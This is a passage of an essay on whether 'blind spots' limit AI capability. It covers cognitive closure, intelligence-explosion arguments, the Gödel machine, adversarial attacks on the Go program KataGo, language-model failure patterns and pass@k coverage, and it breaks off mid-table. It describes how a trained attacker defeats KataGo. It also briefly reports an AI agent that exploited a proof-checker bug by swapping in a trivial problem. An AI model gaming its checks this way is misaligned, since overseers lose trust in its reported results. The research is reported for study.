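This is a problem for Deutsch and Ruthenis, because much of their position's appeal comes from people's success with every kind of system they have studied. How much this record proves depends on whether a closed domain would leave a trace, meaning an effect that people notice but repeatedly fail to explain. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ten domains are closed to people and that none are. Suppose also that each closed domain has the same chance of leaving a trace.

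| Chance that a closed domain leaves a trace | Chance that all ten stay hidden | Probability of closed domains if no trace appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A perfect record of explaining what people notice is strong evidence against closed domains if such domains often leave a trace, but no evidence if they leave none, as in the first row. McGinn would deny that the record is perfect, because everyone notices consciousness and nobody has explained it. But it may be a problem that people haven't solved yet.

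A closed domain that leaves no trace can still matter, because a mind can miss opportunities without noticing. The agent with the dogmatic prior never tries the second slot machine, so nothing it observes suggests that it is missing anything. Similarly, for most of history, nobody saw the lack of radio as a failure. People eventually discovered radio waves, but other equally valuable possibilities could still be hidden in the same way.

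### From one kind of mind to every mind

A problem that is closed to humans may still be open to other minds. McGinn calls a problem *relatively* closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not, and *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could. He thinks most closed problems are only relatively closed. Armadillos can't do arithmetic, for example, but people can. He is undecided about whether the problem of consciousness is relatively or absolutely closed. A mind that thought about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find it easy, but he isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

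A problem is a blind spot for one mind only if another mind could solve it. The argument from a fixed make-up, if it works, shows that every mind has some problem it can't solve. Every problem might still be solvable by some mind, just as every lock can have a key even though no single key opens them all.

The argument gives more support to premise 4, that agents do not escape their blind spots by improving. If a mind can't form a certain concept, making it faster won't help, and a successor that forms concepts in the same way will have the same blind spot. But successors don't have to form concepts the way their makers do. Wolpert suggests that minds we design might be able to conceive of things we can't. Their designers would not need to understand those things, since natural selection produced people who understand prime numbers through a process that involves no understanding.

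To set a ceiling on capability, closure would also have to affect problems that capability depends on, and consciousness is probably not one of them. McGinn's argument depends on the claim that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, which is why he thinks brain research will never lead to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. If he is right, a mind that never understood consciousness could still learn to explain every physical event, including everything that happens in a brain.

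## Whether an agent can find and repair its own blind spots

Premise 4 of the argument from blind spots is that greater capability does not remove them, because an agent's existing predispositions shape how it improves itself. The ceiling claim depends on this premise, since if agents can find and repair their own blind spots, the ones they start with need not stop their growth.

### Raj's limit on efficient learning

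Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, defends a version of premise 4 and tries to quantify it. He considers agents that have to learn, without a teacher, to reach goals in an unfamiliar environment. They have unlimited memory and computation, so he counts only the resources that learning uses up in the world, such as time and energy.

Raj argues that no finite agent can learn every set of goals efficiently. To learn a particular set efficiently, an agent must start with certain pieces of information about the environment, which he calls *Microconcepts*. An agent that lacks them can acquire them only through evolutionary change, in which it changes itself without knowing whether the change will help and then tests the result in the environment.

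He estimates how much longer this search takes than efficient learning. Suppose an agent lacks *C* bits of information and must get up to *R* bits right at once before its performance improves. In each generation, the search tests all 2^*R* ways of setting those bits and keeps the best, so it needs *C*/*R* generations. The tests grow longer as the agent can learn more, so the average test takes about half as long as the last one. The search therefore takes ½ × 2^*R* × *C*/*R* times as long as efficient learning.

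In Raj's example, *C* is 400 million bits, within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. He sets *R* at 30 and assumes that the finished agent needs 25 years to learn what a person learns in that time. The search takes about 13 million generations. With a billion agents tested at once, an average generation lasts 12.5 years and the whole search about 170 million years. Raj concludes that AI systems could not produce ever more powerful successors very quickly.

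He presents the principles behind this estimate as hypotheses, without proof. The estimate is also for an agent that starts with no information about its environment. An agent that lacked only 300 bits would need ten generations, or 250 years if each test took the full 25 years. If the average test took a minute, as it might in a simulator, finding all 400 million bits would take about 25 years. Building an accurate simulator takes a lot of knowledge about the world, but AI systems can learn much of it from people, and Raj's thesis leaves out teaching.

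The thesis is also hard to test. Human genes have changed little since the Stone Age, yet people have learned physics. Raj could reply that the genome already contained the Microconcepts for physics. But then we can't tell from his thesis how much an agent can learn with its present structure, and people have learned a great deal with theirs.

### Searching for the unknown

The blogger Alexander Kruel raises a related objection in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He argues that an agent can search methodically for the answer to a question it has, but it is unclear how it could look for ideas it doesn't know exist. He compares intelligence to a searchlight. If each discovery lies farther from the last, a brighter light may not be enough to reach the next one. Kruel accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution, such as planning ahead, but thinks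 both depend on "dumb luck" for anything really new. He also suggests that noise in the human brain helps people make discoveries by distracting them from the obvious path.

Luck plays a part in discovery, but an agent can improve its chances by running more trials and following up unexpected results. When mould killed Alexander Fleming's bacteria by chance in 1928, he knew enough to see that it mattered.

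Kruel also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero has since done this. Genewein and colleagues explain that it uses a neural network to guide a search for good moves and then trains the network on what the search finds. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero's learning algorithm stays the same throughout, but its predispositions towards particular moves change completely. This is a clear case of an agent repairing its own blind spots, but an unusually easy one, because the rules of chess provide a perfect simulator and every game ends in a definite result.

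### The abstraction barrier

Today's AI systems learn mainly from material in which people have already described the world in their own concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that this limits what AI systems can discover, and call the limit the *abstraction barrier*. The hypothesis comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts and that doing so takes an agent with experiences, which can connect physical reality to symbols. If he is right, AI systems could still recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory, but they would not get beyond them.

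Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

The claim about the model is probably right, but the example does not show that computation is the problem. A person shut in a library of the same books would also be very unlikely to arrive at relativity. Physicists developed it with the help of telescopes and experiments, which the imagined model doesn't have. The model may be limited by its source of data rather than by the way it forms concepts.

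Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need to form concepts from raw sensor data and check them against the physical world, which would slow self-improvement to the pace of experiments. They leave open whether this barrier exists. They also report that AI-guided searches have found mathematical constructions and algorithms outside the systems' training data. This is evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have written, though such discoveries can be built entirely from existing concepts.

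### Good's argument and Chalmers' premises

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is also a reply to premise 4, because the machines an intelligent machine designs need not share its predispositions.

Chalmers defends each step of this argument separately. His first premise is that there will be human-level AI. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He adds that the brain is a machine that people will probably be able to emulate.

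The second premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow human-level AI. Chalmers thinks it will if people build human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can improve. Brain emulation alone would not be enough, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

The third premise, that superintelligence will come next, rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But he acknowledges that returns might diminish. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

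He divides the possible obstacles into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles* prevent an ability from amplifying itself. Returns may diminish, humans may be near the upper limit of intelligence, or they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves.
- *Correlation obstacles* arise when one ability grows without bringing others with it. Programming ability might grow enormously, for example, while the ability to make peace did not.
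- *Manifestation obstacles* keep agents from using the abilities they have. They include disasters, shortages, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building successors.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation, but blind spots belong in the first two groups of obstacles. An agent could get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in so many ways that some small change usually leads to a better one, and that a designer can also jump to a promising design that is quite different. He concedes that some designs may still be out of reach, but expects the reachable ones to go far beyond human ability.

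His reply to correlation obstacles is that an agent does not need every ability itself, as long as it gets better at creating systems that have them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguishes a system's *direct reach* (what it can do now) from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it could eventually do through systems it builds. He argues that different forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others, and that humans have it too if they can build any form of superintelligence. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) likewise separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

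An agent may therefore be able to solve a problem in its blind spot indirectly, by building something that can solve it. The programmers of Deep Blue built a machine that found chess moves they could not have found themselves. But they knew they wanted good chess moves. To overcome a blind spot it doesn't know about, an agent has to build something general enough to come across the problem without being told what to look for.

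Even if indirect reach is very wide, growth may be slow. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible growth assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites research showing that exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in areas such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, without a matching increase in computers' intelligence.

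Intelligence can keep growing without a ceiling even if it becomes harder to improve. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) adapts a model from Bostrom in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises with intelligence, as Benthall supposes, the rate of growth settles at a constant value, so there is no explosion, but intelligence still passes every level eventually. A ceiling requires returns to fall much faster, as in Chalmers' example of gains that halve with each generation.

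### Predispositions that evidence can change

In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its setting. He asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to control it, since the brain is built for a body with hands, a mouth and a moving head. He also points out that people need human culture to develop human intelligence. In his view, improving the brain alone cannot increase intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not increase a factory's output.

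Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the octopus example depends on whether the brain's expectations can change. He compares two ways of predicting a coin toss. A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. *Laplace's rule* adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the tosses so far, then uses the resulting share of heads as the probability that the next toss is heads. If it starts with another 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails, it also begins at 73%.

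Suppose the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time. The rules then give heads these probabilities:

| Tosses seen | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule, starting at 73% | Laplace's rule, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 40% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 13% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 7.7% | 7.0% |

The first two rules start with the same prediction, but only the fixed rule can't change it. Yudkowsky says the part of the brain that controls movement could resemble either rule. He doubts the difference matters much, because people sitting at a console could use their full intelligence to learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly planes.

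Benthall lists four ways a predicting agent might improve: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, a better prior and better data. He argues that it can never intelligently improve its prior, since a prior is by definition what the agent assumes before it has any data. This is true, but the table shows that Laplace's rule doesn't need a better prior, because the data eventually outweigh it. Benthall sees no upper limit on how much an agent can gain from better data, but argues that it can't get better data just by rewriting itself. His argument therefore rules out an intelligence explosion by pure thought more than it rules out repair.

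Yudkowsky also argues that an agent's need for some experience does not mean it needs so much that progress will be slow. He calls a similar mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. He challenges anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence to explain why the same argument would not also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet's argument does not meet this challenge, because a chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings.

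This comparison is strong evidence that blind spots in one kind of mind do not limit how intelligent its descendants can become. But the human brain took millions of years to evolve, so the comparison does not rule out Raj's claim that such changes are slow. Chollet himself does not argue for a limit. He expects civilisation to keep getting better at solving problems and eventually to create AI more intelligent than any one person.

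### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. He named it the *Gödel machine* after the logician Kurt Gödel. Nobody has built a complete one, but the design shows exactly how an agent's starting point can limit its improvement.

1. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its initial code, how its environment may behave and the goal it should pursue, such as earning as much reward as possible.
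2. While the program runs, another part of the machine searches for proofs that follow from the axioms and from what the machine has observed.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the present one and continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The new program can replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

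The third step compares switching now with continuing to search, so the machine won't switch for a small gain if searching longer has a higher expected value.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The statement that a certain rewrite would help may be one of these, in which case the machine has to skip that rewrite no matter how much computing power it has. Genewein and colleagues add that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself.

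Mistaken axioms are probably a bigger problem in practice. Suppose the axioms state that every lock opens with one of three codes. The machine can prove that it should try the most common one first, but it can't prove that trying a fourth would help. It may even prove that it should delete the part of its program that tries other codes, to save time.

When none of the three codes opens a lock, the machine's observations contradict its axioms. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any change is an improvement. A designer can avoid this by writing axioms that treat the share of locks with other codes as unknown. Each lock that stays shut raises the machine's estimate of that share, until it can prove that a fourth try is worthwhile.

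The goal also limits what the machine can prove. If it earns a reward only for locks that open on the first try, learning the rarer codes may bring it no benefit.

Premise 4 is true of a Gödel machine in the sense that its starting axioms and goal fix which improvements it can prove. Most real self-improvement relies on tests instead. An agent that keeps whatever scores best can adopt improvements that nobody could prove, but the tests may have blind spots of their own. Genewein and colleagues warn that automated tests mostly check for behaviour that their designers expected. In one case study they describe, one of the AI agents trying to prove difficult conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. If those agents had chosen their successors by score alone, they might have favoured ones that exploited the bug over ones that were better at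 mathematics.

### What it takes to notice a failure

Whether an agent can repair a blind spot depends first on what evidence the blind spot leaves. In the easiest case, the agent fails and can see that it has failed. For example, a fixed rule that gives heads a probability of 73% will soon look wrong if heads come up 7% of the time. Feedback from the world is enough to reveal such a blind spot, but only after the agent has failed. Rare failures take longer to notice. If a fault causes one failure in 1,000 cases, an agent needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

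In other cases, the evidence is there but the agent doesn't recognise it. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails. Laplace's rule soon gives heads a probability of about 50% on every toss, and since half the tosses are heads, its predictions look accurate. A person could spot the pattern at once, but the rule uses only the totals. An agent that relied on the rule would need outside help or a lucky guess about what else to check to find it.

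How long guessing takes depends mainly on how much the agent has to guess at once. If the missing idea takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. The table shows how long it would take to test them all.

| Length of the missing idea | A million tests per second | One experiment per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second | 2,900 years |
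| 40 bits | 13 days | 3 billion years |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years | 3 million billion years |

The search is much shorter if the agent can see partial progress. If every ten correct bits bring a noticeable improvement, the agent can find a 60-bit idea in six stages of at most 1,024 tests each. At one experiment per day, that takes under 17 years. Raj's formula also implies a shorter search, because the length of the search grows exponentially with the number of bits that must be right at once, but only in proportion to the square of the total number missing. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for ideas that bring no benefit until they are nearly complete.

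The hardest blind spots for an agent to find are those that its own behavior keeps out of its evidence. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has such a blind spot because it never tries the second slot machine. An occasional random try would reveal the blind spot with almost no loss of reward, but only because the punishment the agent expects is imaginary. If the punishment were real, the agent would lose all its future rewards after a single try.

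Random exploration also helps little when an opportunity appears only after a long series of correct actions. Forty choices between two options can be made in about a trillion ways, and someone who bought parts at random would be very unlikely to end up with a radio. People found radio waves through theory, when James Clerk Maxwell predicted them in the 1860s from what was known about electricity and magnetism. Heinrich Hertz produced them about twenty years later. An agent can find hidden opportunities this way without trying everything, if those opportunities follow the same laws as things it can already observe.

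## Blind spots in Go programs and language models

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had a blind spot that those practice games did not reveal. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to attack it. The attacker plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

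### How the attack on KataGo works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Like AlphaZero, the Go program KataGo guides its search with a neural network, which also estimates the program's chance of winning. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

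The attacker trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. While searching, it could check how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but it could not see the network's weights. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too soon, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. A new attacker they trained against the patched program found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

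The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the new strategy. The attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

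KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many. Searching that much takes over an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

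This is a blind spot in the strict sense, because amateurs can easily learn to handle the rings even though they examine far fewer positions than KataGo. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

Legg's diagonal argument already implied that an opponent with a copy of a predictor can construct a sequence that defeats it. The attack on KataGo also relied on a copy of its target. But the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect a winning strategy simple enough for a person to learn, or one that works on programs the attacker has never encountered, as the KataGo attack sometimes did.

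### What the blind spot costs

The attack hardly affects KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, so how much the blind spot lowers its overall win rate depends on how many opponents use the attack. Suppose KataGo beats 99% of the people who play it normally and 3% of those who use the attack. If one opponent in 1,000 uses it, KataGo still wins 98.9% of its games. If half do, it wins only 51%.

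If a blind spot does little harm on average, that is therefore reassuring only while nobody has a reason to look for it. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. Financial markets, like Go, give people a reason to look, because traders can profit from finding mistakes in a rival's program.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

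In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published the attack, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the attack under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one of the resulting versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

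Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a transformer adapted to images. They trained a program of this type from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

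| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, attack positions in training | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, attack positions in training | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more attack positions | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
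| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none withstood newly trained attackers. In a different exploit, the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more. The separately trained attacker in the table took less than 5% as much computing power to train as the program it played against. It beat that program at 512 visits but almost always lost at 4,096.

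KataGo learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general. After the nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, but an attacker could beat it again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that such changes make little difference to a human player.

The blind spot may not be permanent. Defending against any one attack takes little computing power, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds.

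Go also gives little support to the strict form of premise 2, that getting better at some problems must mean getting worse at others. A perfect player would handle the rings and ordinary games equally well, so in principle a repair need not weaken the program. A real network might still get slightly worse at ordinary play if it spends much of its training on strange positions, a tradeoff that Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept.

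### Where KataGo's blind spot comes from

Convolutional networks detect local patterns, but a ring can stretch across most of the board. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails for large groups. Vision transformers can relate distant points directly, so if he was right, a program that uses a vision transformer might be immune. Tseng and colleagues concluded from the last result in the table that convolution was not the cause, though they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

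They suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces opponents that build such rings on purpose, so its training does little to teach it how to judge them. *Adversarial policies in Go* also gives a smaller example. When the professional Ryan Li played the transformer program, he used the flying dagger opening, a weak point of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had fixed it with hand-made training positions. The transformer program trained without those positions, and the weakness seems to have come back.

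Self-play is probably not the whole explanation either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. In a test based on 24 games from the original attack, the probability of a successful attack was 70% against the purely convolutional network and 24% against the one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The network's design therefore seems to matter, and learning from people did not prevent the problem. A possible explanation for both studies' results is that these rings are rare in games between good players, human or machine. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their improved network, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that one might succeed considerably more often.

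*Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's training website, mentions further training through 2025 to fix blind spots and other misjudgments. More recently, the project released networks based on transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against newly trained attackers, so as of 2026 it is unclear whether the blind spot is gone. The failure of a transformer program in 2024 is a reason not to assume that it is.

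### Predicting the failures of language models

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to search for it. Researchers can also use the way an AI system learned to predict where it will fail. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that learned mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text. They expected the models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter, and to do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of equal difficulty.

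One task was to decode a *shift cipher*, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The method is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the Internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

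| Task for GPT-4 | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | likely answer: 51% | unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | likely answer: 97% | unlikely answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common version: 42% | rare version: 23% |

As a simplified example, suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that context. A system that combines the two will favour the wrong word by 10 to 1. If it works more carefully and the letters favour the right word by 10,000 to 1, it will favour the right word by 100 to 1. Its preference for common words is the same in both cases, but it causes errors only when the evidence from the letters is weak.

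This would also explain why a model that reasons before it answers should do better but still show some of the pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems step by step. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best.

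The model o1 usually scored about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter version. But near-perfect scores can hide a difference in ability between versions. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical.

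These models are now old, and their accuracies are not a guide to those of current models. The results are still of interest because the researchers correctly predicted a pattern of failure from the training task, and a change in training greatly reduced it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running computer code might remove the effect. A correct program for the cipher works equally well on any message, however unlikely, so a model that writes and runs one no longer has to rely on how likely the text is.

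Few people need to decode unlikely sentences, but a preference for likely text could matter in science too. A new scientific idea may be unlikely text because nobody has written it before. The cipher experiments don't test whether language models miss good ideas for this reason.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect AI to have uneven abilities like these. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems can far exceed people at some things while making mistakes few people would. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of *savant systems*, which surpass humans in some skills and fall well short in others.

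Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize the habit of ranking all minds on a single scale. If there were such a scale, a mistake that no person would make might show that a system ranks below people. For example, an image-recognition program can mislabel a picture that someone has altered in a way people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, and they compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

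They apply the same caution to successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not show that they have all the abilities that people with high scores tend to have. KataGo shows that a narrow test can badly mislead in either direction, even within one game. Someone who tested it only on rings would think it a poor player, while someone who watched only its ordinary games would not know that an amateur could learn to beat it.

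Related failures can still reveal more than a single odd mistake does. McCoy and colleagues found the same preference for likely text in several different tasks, which is evidence of a general weakness. The comparison with optical illusions is also incomplete, because even when an illusion persists after we know about it, we can measure the lines and stop trusting our eyes. A KataGo network with fixed settings will repeat its misjudgment in the next game unless someone retrains it or gives it another way to remember.

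The release notes for KataGo 1.16.4 describe a modest step in that direction. If the program discovers a good move it had overlooked while a user explores a line of play, an experimental feature stores the move, making the program much more likely to find it when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature was off by default, and it relies on a user exploring the right line of play.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two have different architectures. This prediction is less convincing than their warning about single tests. Different architectures are likely to make different mistakes, but that does not guarantee that any particular human advantage will last. For example, a pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people have no remaining advantage over it in any kind of long division.

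## How much of a problem set AI systems cover as they scale

The attack on KataGo and the cipher tests each exposed one kind of blind spot. Researchers estimate how much a system misses altogether by letting it attempt each problem in a fixed set many times and calculating the share it solves at least once. This share is the system's counted coverage of the set, and the number of attempts per problem is its budget.

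### Coverage by repeated attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their attempts at the same problem differ. Researchers have the model make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 5 correct answers in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Coverage is the average pass@*k* over all the problems in a set.

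A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, gives 40% in this example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that this formula consistently underestimates pass@*k*. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a researcher estimates pass@2 from two attempts. The simpler formula gives 0% if both fail, 75% if one succeeds and 100% if both do. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these estimates average 62.5%. The first formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75%.

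*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage grew with the number of attempts. The models it tested are now old, but the pattern is still instructive.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | software repairs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B | programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
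| Pythia-160M | mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, eight sizes | programming contests (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type any given text. Similarly, a model that gives every sequence of words some probability would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. Its predispositions determine how many attempts it needs, as they do for the agent with eight tries at the lock, and that number can be impractically large. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models scored zero because they were trained on less code.

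Solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. A program can check code by running tests. On mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues found that one Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the largest increase in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

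### Whether reinforcement learning narrows coverage

Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and making successful attempts more likely in future. It works best where a program can check the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, points out that flattery has no effect on such a program, while a model that grades answers has weaknesses that training can exploit.

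This training might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Pass@k helps tell these apart. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

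Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared trained models with the *base models* they came from on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at *k* = 128.

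In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
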